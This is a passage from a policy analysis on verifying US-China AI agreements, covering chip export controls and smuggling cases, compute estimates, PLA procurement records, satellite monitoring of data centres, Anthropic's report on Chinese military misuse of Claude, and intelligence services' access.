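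Test accounts might be easier to share than documents. If American evaluators could use an account without content filters, they could test a closed model for dangerous abilities before its release, much as they already test open-weight models. Bessent's proposal to exchange best practices for testing models before release could be a start, although it would not commit either side to giving the other access.

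Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found strong overlap in their concern about limited transparency for users. They collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of their main American sources. A government that wants companies to explain an AI system to its users may still object to explaining it to a rival country.

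The usefulness of shared filings would depend on whether the company was cheating alone or with Beijing's approval. If a company had broken a cap without Beijing's knowledge, its filing might contain a training data figure that revealed the breach, and Chinese inspectors could demand more information. If Beijing had approved the breach, the CAC could send Washington a false figure or leave the model out. Foreign analysts could still compare a false figure with published weights and estimates of the company's chips. If the model stayed inside the laboratory, they would have no figure to compare, because the company would not have had to file the model.

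## Chip smuggling and export-control cases

Even an unreleased model needs chips, which are easier to count than models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of those. Chip purchases leave paperwork, and a large training run needs many chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier training example, completing 10²⁶ operations in ninety days takes about 32,000.

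The United States restricts which chips China can buy, so smugglers who supply restricted chips have a strong reason to hide the trade from the US government. How well they have hidden it is a rough guide to how well outsiders could detect a hidden Chinese stockpile. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese government never promised to respect American export controls, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China.

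### What China may buy

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that in April 2025 BIS began to require a licence even for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. The US government relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

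Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed some chip exports to China case by case instead of refusing them by default, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The policy covers chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, exceed that limit. Exporters must also provide certifications about American supply, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

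IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the policy could allow up to a million chips into China. Grunewald estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that only about 40,000 H200s had arrived by November. Nvidia has since stopped selling AI chips to China even though American rules allow it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

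The rules also apply outside China. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that advanced chips going to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company and the exporter files certain reports. It also restricts exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Sellers with pending deals have 90 days to obtain the new licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

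### The main cases

In February 2025, after police received an anonymous tip, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers in 2023 and 2024 about where servers would go. Prosecutors later put the transactions at $390 million, a figure that appears in the Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Epoch AI attributes about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth $250 million, to the cloud company Aperia, and about 5,600, worth $140 million, to another defendant. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

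The first American prosecutions involved fewer chips. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people in Florida over 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which it said had gone to China between October 2024 and January 2025. In December it announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty. The company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China based on the plea deal, which is firmer evidence than an untested accusation.

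A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and others over the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went on to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. Grunewald, citing press reports, identifies the buyer as a Bangkok firm. Its orders would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total, so anyone who saw both figures had reason to ask where the servers were.

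On 8 December the Justice Department added a Chinese executive to the case, alleging that he arranged shipments for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports allegations that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of the executive's own companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radars. The Supermicro co-founder is awaiting trial.

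Megaspeed had already attracted attention because of its size. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the American government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

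Each delay in the table runs from the alleged shipments (in Singapore's case, the false statements) to the first charges or major press report.

| Case | Scale | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | About 15,600 chips, $390 million | Anonymous tip to police | Up to about two years |
| Florida | 400 chips | Federal investigation | 10–13 months |
| Hao Global | 1,776 chips | Federal investigation | 7–14 months |
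| Supermicro | About 80,000 chips, $2.5 billion | Federal investigation | At least 10 months |
| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 chips, disputed | Press reports, then Nvidia's audit | Up to about two years |

American officials sometimes knew about these cases before the public did. Epoch AI notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment. A government checking whether a pledge was being kept would care more about the date of the hold than about when the public found out.

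The Supermicro case also bears on the critics' first premise, that American conduct quickly becomes public. The accused include senior people at a US-listed company with employees, auditors and shareholders in the United States, yet the alleged scheme handled $2.5 billion of servers before charges appeared.

### Which developers used the chips

Prosecutors have learned more about the sellers than about the people who eventually used the chips. In February 2026 Reuters reported a senior American official's claim that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, so outsiders could not check the claim.

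The evidence about Moonshot comes from financing filings in China, which Grunewald cites. They indicate that a drone distributor owns banned Nvidia servers in China, which it acquired from an online alcohol retailer's subsidiary, and rents them to Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, lenders' paperwork revealed Moonshot's use of banned servers, which its technical reports did not.

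Government procurement records also show Chinese institutions buying restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China in trade data from 2023 to 2025. These were worth about $13.4 million, or about half a percent of the value of the Supermicro sales. C4ADS could count only chips that the documents named, and a server contract may not list the chips inside.

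### Estimating the total

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its researchers modelled small shipments through shell companies and larger ones through cloud companies acting as fronts. They ran the calculation many times with different plausible values for the number of sellers and the size of their orders. As a separate check, they found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although they considered the sellers' figures unreliable.

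Epoch AI updated the estimate in April 2026. The update counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated speed, because one B200 can do the work of more than two H100s. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute.

That figure combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known allegations, lowers that number because some claims may be false and some shipments may have failed, then raises it to account for undetected cases. The median result is 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, which gives 700,000. Its inputs for 2024 are assumed ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller.

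Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers may have had to mislead Malaysian officials about the destination, but they had less reason to mislead Chinese officials, so China's own published statistics are among the best evidence of the smuggling.

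*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, uses trade data to support its claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the earlier figure of 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.15 million H100s. Nanos, Patel and Sherman acknowledge that import and export figures never match exactly, and that the customs category includes ordinary servers. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000–450,000, far too high for ordinary machines. Some of the evidence is private, so outsiders can't reproduce the full estimate.

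### Dividing by an unknown

All estimates based on known cases have the same weakness. If investigators find F chips and their chance of finding any given chip is d, the total is about

T = F / d

If investigators find 10,000 smuggled chips, the total number smuggled is 20,000 if they catch half of all smuggled chips, but 200,000 if they catch one in twenty. No amount of detail about the chips they found can show what share they caught.

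Epoch AI assumes that d is probably between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, although one of its notes gives the upper end as 60%. Applying the wider range directly to 300,000 alleged chips gives a total of 375,000 to 3 million. The median draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are at best loosely comparable to chip smuggling.

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents (89%) in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversion cases. If Nvidia really has found all of Megaspeed's chips, the total falls to about 171,000. Dividing that total by a single detection rate, d, would still be crude, because a scheme with tens of thousands of chips involves more people who might talk than one that sells 300 at a time.

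Two independent lists of cases would help estimate the total number of smuggled chips. Suppose police find 10,000 chips, reporters separately find 8,000, and 4,000 are on both lists. The reporters then found 40% of the chips that police found. If they found the same share of all smuggled chips, the total is 8,000 / 0.4, or 20,000. But the real overlap is uncertain, because Epoch AI could not tell how many of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China came from the Supermicro scheme. Police and reporters also follow each other's leads, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

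### Trackable or hidden?

There is some reason for optimism about verification. Investigators have reconstructed chains of sales across several countries, sometimes down to the number of chips. Catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments, so the record of past smuggling improves with time. The detection rate, d, depends partly on how hard governments look, so Washington could raise it even if China remained just as secretive. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million, more than double the $55 million that BIS spent each year on enforcing export controls.

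A critic can reply that the estimates vary enormously, and that even for the discovered schemes, the delay of about a year is longer than a ninety-day training run. Most of the evidence also came from places where American or allied investigators could demand records. Few cases show which building in China holds the chips or what the chips are computing.

Both readings are reasonable, but the critic's matters more for a compute cap. Even Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents is nine times the number needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in ninety days. The known sales, however, suggest that the chips are widely scattered. A buyer with 300 of them could complete less than 1% of such a run in that time, so a secret programme would first have to gather or link them. The smuggling record may also overstate the detection rate, because Chinese buyers could advertise, borrow against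 their servers and file customs forms without breaking Chinese law. If Beijing were hiding a breach of its own pledge, it could stop publishing those records.

### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese developer can use restricted chips without importing them by renting servers in another country, sending its data there and bringing back the trained model. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal before the November rule. In March 2025, Chinese engineers carried hard drives of data to Malaysia to build models there, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised.

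Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's AI compute by more than 60%. The November rule makes data centres and exporters check who owns their customers, but Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

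A count of chips inside China misses the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, but rented compute may be easier to monitor than smuggled compute. The provider is outside China, keeps billing records and often depends on American suppliers. A court or regulator could demand those records, but could not get them from a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

### Chips made in China

Chips made and sold within China don't cross a border or generate foreign invoices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power while official Nvidia exports were on hold, at least by the chips' rated speed. Huawei is still small by world standards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia,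 has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

Engineers can learn much about Chinese chips by taking them apart. They buy a sample, remove the packaging and photograph the circuits under a microscope, looking for the recognisable features that each manufacturer's process leaves. In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone within days of its launch. It found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the processor with a more advanced process than American officials had expected.

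In October 2024, TechInsights found a part made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip, although American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC alerted the American government. Lennart Heim, a researcher then at the RAND Corporation, later estimated that TSMC had made almost three million parts of that design. The newer Ascend 910C uses two of them, so they would be enough for at most 1.5 million of those chips. A 2025 teardown of the 910C found more parts from TSMC, along with memory from two South Korean companies.

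A teardown can therefore expose a hidden supplier, and the supplier's records can then show how many parts it supplied. This works less well as Huawei replaces foreign parts with Chinese ones, because SMIC has no reason to give foreigners its production figures. Investigators also need a chip to take apart, and one that Huawei made only for the Chinese state might never reach the market.

### One-seventh of America's compute

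Epoch AI calculates from customs records and estimates of domestic production that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity abroad. It estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about 14% of a world total of 20 million. This share is higher than Epoch AI's partly because it includes rented chips. King projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as America in 2026, a figure that excludes rented chips.

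Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because the data cover only verified systems. They left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information. Analysts can therefore be fairly confident that the United States has several times as much compute as China, but they could miss a hundred thousand chips.

Such a count is more useful for checking a high cap than a low one. The gap between ChinaTalk's low and high estimates is 3 million H100-equivalents, almost a hundred times what a ninety-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs, so outsiders could never use the count to confirm that China was respecting a cap at that level. If all 4.8 million chips in the high estimate worked on one run for ninety days, they would complete about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations. Outsiders could be fairly sure, without inspections, that China was not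 breaking a cap above that figure. But American companies have several times as many chips and might be able to exceed it, so the cap would restrain only the United States. This asymmetry would result from China's shortage of chips rather than its secrecy.

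## Public records on Chinese military and state AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have published documents that reveal some of what the Chinese state uses its chips for, which a count of chips doesn't show. The PLA publishes them because it wants AI from companies that have never worked for it, and those companies need to know about a contract to bid for it.

### From a tender to a finding

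Open-source intelligence is analysis built from lawfully available material. Analysts download procurement notices in bulk, pick out the ones about AI, translate them, and record the buyer, the winning bidder and the price. Then they look up each winner. Papers show who a laboratory works with, patents show what it has designed, and job advertisements show which skills an employer wants and where.

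*Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found, for example, that Shanghai Jiao Tong University had won 15 AI-related PLA contracts in two years. The university had also signed research agreements with state aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and in 2022 its president publicly praised its work on joining civilian and military research. According to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, its contracts included one for a maritime "kill-web", a network linking sensors to weapons. This is strong evidence that the university works for the military, but it doesn't show whether the kill-web works.

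Sorting the notices is hard because few of them concern AI. If 1.9% do, a filter that catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest would find about 180 real AI contracts and 196 false ones among 10,000 notices. McFaul and colleagues therefore used two filters, a list of Chinese keywords and one of OpenAI's smaller models. They accepted the result when the filters agreed and had a person decide the remaining cases.

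Even so, "AI-related" is a loose label. The study's keywords for contract titles include the Chinese words for "data", "server" and "experiment", and its definition covers data collection and hardware that "may incorporate" AI, so some of the contracts are probably for ordinary computing.

### What the PLA wanted and who supplied it

CSET's work on these records began with *Harnessed Lightning* (October 2021), which found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. About 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts concerned AI. CSET judged that the PLA was spending roughly as much on AI as the American military. The study predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly useful as history.

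The two newer studies cover 2023 and 2024. McFaul and colleagues examined notices of contracts the PLA awarded. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined the PLA's requests for proposals, which describe what it wants in more detail than the award notices do.

| Study | Documents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 343 award notices | April–November 2020 |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 award notices | January 2023–December 2024 |
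| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests for proposals | January 2023–December 2024 |

In the second study, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, and 72% of those were companies that reported no state ownership. The state-owned groups won fewer contracts but much bigger ones, worth $747,340 on average compared with $170,048. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won the most contracts, with 90. Among companies that reported no state ownership, iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20, including one for a speech translation system.

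The requests are surprisingly specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest from news and social media, find ships and submarines, make and detect deepfakes, or recover deleted data from phones. Some were for models from DeepSeek, and Probasco and colleagues also found evidence that the PLA was seeking chips designed by Nvidia and AMD. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes, and none was for a major weapons system.

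The Chinese military publishes thousands of such requests, so it is less closed than the critics' second premise implies. Among award notices that give a price, the average is about $256,000. The Pentagon's daily announcements cover only contracts worth at least $7.5 million, though American procurement databases list smaller ones too.

### What the notices leave out

The documents are all unclassified, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows what share of the PLA's AI purchases they cover. Of the 2,857 award notices, 767 (27%) give no price. The other 2,090 add up to $535.5 million over two years. The PLA's total spending on AI in that period would be about $1.1 billion if these priced notices covered half of it, and $10.7 billion if they covered 5%. Estimates of chip smuggling have the same problem.

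The researchers are also missing a set of notices from January to April 2023, so they compared only May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20%, although the study gives it as 16%. The increase could mean that the PLA bought more AI or that it published notices for more of its purchases.

For the sample pledges, the size of the contracts matters more than their number. At the earlier price of $3 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $210 million, roughly 800 times the average priced contract. These notices would almost certainly not include a military programme to break a compute cap, or software for nuclear command, which any government would classify. The requests do show that the PLA wants AI to advise senior commanders, partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgment. American negotiators could reasonably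 ask how close such advice will come to a nuclear decision.

### Data centres seen from above

Large training runs need data centres, which leave a different set of records. Chinese local governments approve investments and publish tenders for construction and equipment. In July 2025 Bloomberg used such documents and company filings to identify about three dozen data centres planned for China's western deserts. Their operators intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, but the documents contained no explanation of how the operators would get them.

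Commercial satellite images can show whether anyone built what the documents describe. Analysts can also use them to make a rough estimate of a data centre's capacity, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. They count the cooling units on the roof or beside the hall and multiply by the heat each can remove. A site with 100 units that each remove 1.3 megawatts can support about 130 megawatts of equipment, enough for around 100,000 H100s by the figure used earlier.

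That is a maximum. The real number could be much lower because operators install spare cooling, and a hall full of chips looks the same from above as one with empty racks. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that Chinese companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. It cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. Counting buildings would have greatly overestimated China's working compute.

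The timing of a data center's power use can help show whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, which even an exact chip count would not reveal. During training, thousands of chips work in step and pause together, which makes power use swing. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. Customer demand tends to rise and fall over the day. But an outsider would need frequent meter readings to see the difference, and an operator could hide the swings with batteries or meaningless calculations.

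Companies that sell intelligence about China also publish maps and totals. Strider Technologies, an American firm, counted more than 250 Chinese AI data centres, but that total includes announced sites as well as completed ones, and a vendor has a commercial interest in an alarming number. Each entry is best treated as a lead, to be checked by looking for an official approval, a picture of the finished building and some sign of a power connection.

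### Chinese military users in Claude's logs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes three cases in which people in China had used the American company's Claude models for military work, a kind of information that tenders do not contain. Anthropic bars users in China from Claude, but some get in through resellers and false accounts.

One user drafted a specification for a system to aim and time weapons against torpedoes, along with a proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic believes the user was connected to a Chinese defence manufacturer and hoped to sell the system to the navy. Another user built software for jamming radars and choosing which air defences to suppress, and partway through its 12 versions changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account data linked this user to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy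 of Military Sciences. A third user collected public information on foreign microwave weapons and wrote briefings for senior Chinese leaders.

Other sensitive material reached Claude without the users' knowledge. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded customers' requests for its Kimi model to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and showed the customers Claude's answers. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the PLA, had asked Kimi whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. The request included footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside PLA facilities. Working passwords from an engineer at a large state-owned company reached Claude in the same way.

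Anthropic makes a similar accusation against DeepSeek, whose forwarded requests included work on a police database. Civilian agencies also used Claude for surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a Chinese religious affairs intelligence office that had replaced many teams of analysts with a single office and an AI assistant. The office was producing thousands of investigations a month.

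These logs are better evidence than a tender in one respect, because they show work in progress. The US government can also learn from them, since Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. The Chinese government gets less of this information from Americans who use Chinese models, because anyone who runs Kimi on their own servers sends nothing to Moonshot.

But outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also admits that it can't link the torpedo work to a specific organisation. Its cases include only the people it caught, so they don't show how common such use is. The source may also not last. Anthropic could no longer see the work once it banned the accounts, and the user with the Taiwan scenario was already running another model on an internal network. The report gives other military users good reason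 to do the same.

### Sources that have closed

In 2021 CSET published the data behind its first study as *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, so anyone could download and check all 343 notices. Probasco and colleagues could not offer the same access in 2026. They write that the requests they studied are "no longer accessible online", and they omit citations to individual documents, partly because the documents are sensitive. They invite readers with questions to contact them. Their quotations may be accurate, but readers cannot check them independently.

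Other Chinese sources restricted foreign access earlier. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, suspended many foreign libraries' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, citing new rules on sending data abroad. Around the same time the financial data company Wind stopped giving some foreign clients company registration and ownership details. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks' studies of public data, including CSET's, had helped prompt the restrictions.

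The loss of dissertations is serious because they often describe a laboratory's methods and equipment in more detail than journal articles do. Ownership records are needed to count suppliers correctly. McFaul and colleagues reduced 439 repeat winners to 338 by using the companies' own websites and registration data to assign subsidiaries to their parent companies. Without that information, a state-owned group with dozens of research institutes would look like dozens of small, unrelated suppliers.

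Beijing could have reason to restrict public records even if it has no breach to hide. In April 2026 a House committee was about to discuss bills to tighten restrictions on chips for China. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, used the PLA's own documents to argue for such limits. A government that sees its tenders cited in support of sanctions will want to publish fewer of them. The transparency-security trade-off therefore arises even without inspectors, and analysts can lose a source by publishing what they find in it.

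The records are only partly closed. C4ADS was still finding restricted chips in Chinese procurement records from January 2026, and the PLA has to tell unfamiliar suppliers what it wants in order to recruit them. But it could show its requests only to registered Chinese companies. Foreign analysts would then have only the copies they had already saved, which can't reveal a new breach.

### Wish lists and working weapons

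Analysts who worry about missing secret programmes can also make the opposite mistake of assuming the PLA has everything it asks for. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA "is testing" AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence and finding targets. Probasco and colleagues are more careful, writing that the requests don't reveal whether anyone produced a workable system or whether the PLA adopted it. In comments quoted in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, McFaul called the "sheer ambition" of the purchases surprising, which is a judgment about what the PLA wants.

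Comparing requests with awards doesn't show how many projects succeeded. There are about three times as many requests as awards, but one project can produce several documents, and the PLA may not publish every award. The PLA can also abandon a prototype after a company has won the contract and delivered it on time.

Evidence that the PLA is using a system has to come from sources other than tenders. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, won six of the AI-related contracts. It also sold the PLA a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Japan's defence ministry has published photographs of the aircraft and maps of its routes, which show that it is in service. But the photographs don't show how much of the flying or target selection the drone's software does without a human operator, which an agreement on human control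 would need to establish.

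## What each government's intelligence services can see

A government can spy to get information it can't find in public records. This intelligence can help it check a rival's pledge even if the evidence wouldn't convince the public, because only the government itself needs to be convinced. Outsiders have only a partial picture of what either side can see, because agencies hide their successes and trials and leaks expose only some of their failures.

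### What each method could check

Satellites can find large data centres but reveal little about what happens inside them. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the practical limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. An image classifier it cites found every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and agencies may do better than an open-source tool. But smaller sites look much more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

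At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to complete 10²⁶ operations and almost eight years to complete 10²⁷. Satellites are therefore more useful for checking a high cap than a low one. Satellite detection will become harder as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The 32,000 H100s needed for a ninety-day run of 10²⁶ operations draw about 42 megawatts, but chips three years newer could do the same work on about 10.

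Intercepted messages can show what people knew and when they knew it. If a laboratory told a ministry about a serious accident and the ministry then kept quiet, one dated message could prove a breach of the notification pledge. Agencies that break into a laboratory's network could also read its usage logs, which are the best evidence of whether it is complying with the limit on AI systems doing AI research.

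A human source can explain what a project is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that if developers spread training over many small sites, satellites would be less useful but whistleblower programmes could still work. Governments can also encourage informants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites a 1949 American law that admits up to a hundred defectors a year, with their families, and a 1992 law that offered 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists. The draft also borrows the ABM Treaty's promise not to interfere with the other side's "national technical means" of verification, such as satellites.

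| Method | Compute cap | Incident notification | Human control of nuclear use | Limit on AI doing AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Good for large sites | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Intercepted messages | Useful for chip orders and plans | Good | Possible, but well protected | Useful |
| Cyber operations | Good if they reach training logs | Good | Very difficult | Good if they reach usage logs |
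| Human sources | Good | Good | Possible, but rare | Good |

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will matter more because AI will make technical collection cheap and overwhelm analysts with noise and disinformation. But it warns that an adversary's counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where an intelligence officer will meet a source.

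### What American agencies can see in China

American agencies publish few details of what they know about Chinese AI. Their annual threat assessment of March 2025 said China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It gave no estimate of China's compute or unreleased models.

The best public evidence of American access comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that by 2010 the NSA had entered the network at Huawei's headquarters, read executives' emails and copied the source code of products. Huawei is now China's main designer of AI chips, so similar access today could reveal production figures that engineers can't get by taking its chips apart. But Huawei has had 12 years to improve its defences since newspapers reported the intrusion in 2014.

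The CIA's network of sources in China suffered severe losses between late 2010 and 2012. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the Chinese government had killed at least a dozen of the sources and imprisoned others. Investigators disagreed about whether a traitor or a flaw in the agency's secret communications system had exposed them. A former CIA officer, Jerry Chun Shing Lee, received a 19-year sentence in 2019 for conspiring to give secrets to China, but prosecutors did not establish in his case that he had caused the losses.

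The CIA's director said in 2023 that the agency was making progress in rebuilding its network. In October 2024 it published instructions in Mandarin for contacting it safely, and in May 2025 it released two videos aimed at Chinese officials. These campaigns show that the CIA wants more sources, but not how many it has. AI researchers may be easier to approach than party officials because they attend foreign conferences and have colleagues abroad. Chinese authorities seem to be aware of this. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

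### Did DeepSeek take Washington by surprise?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step, as OpenAI's o1 did. American technology shares fell sharply a week later. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the American political scientist Jason Ross Arnold treats the episode as an intelligence failure. He quotes a news article reporting that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggested that the intelligence agencies had not warned them. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* concluded that Western governments had no reliable way to track Chinese AI development.

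The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI had told senior officials it believed it was four to six months ahead, and says R1 challenged that estimate. Measured by public releases, however, the estimate was about right. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and R1 followed 130 days later, or a little over four months.

DeepSeek had also been fairly open. It previewed R1 in November and published its report on V3, including the famous cost figure, in December. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, was already China's top-ranked hedge fund in 2019, and that such trading firms often run their own data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that, according to later analysis, extending existing trends would have predicted R1's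 performance. It also says that Western observers have tended to make the opposite mistake of overestimating Chinese AI.

R1 is therefore weak evidence that China can hide an AI project, and better evidence that American officials can overlook what a Chinese company publishes, much as analysts at first overlooked the Krasnoyarsk radar. It isn't clear that the agencies were surprised, because they may have written warnings that busy officials never read.

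### What Chinese agencies can see in America

In April 2026, Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, described China's methods for acquiring AI technology to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026) explains that China had limited reasons to steal American AI until recently, but that Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos added one. Because outsiders can't test the model, Lohn said, Beijing could learn its abilities only by theft.

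Lohn also thinks Chinese motives are mixed. Beijing blocks American AI services and, when he testified, had not bought the American chips on offer, partly because it wants its own industry and fears that foreign technology could be cut off or tampered with. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee the same month that China's shortages of capital, talent and chips push it towards illegitimate methods. Neither witness focused on treaties, but an intelligence service that breaks in to steal a model could also learn whether its owner was keeping a pledge.

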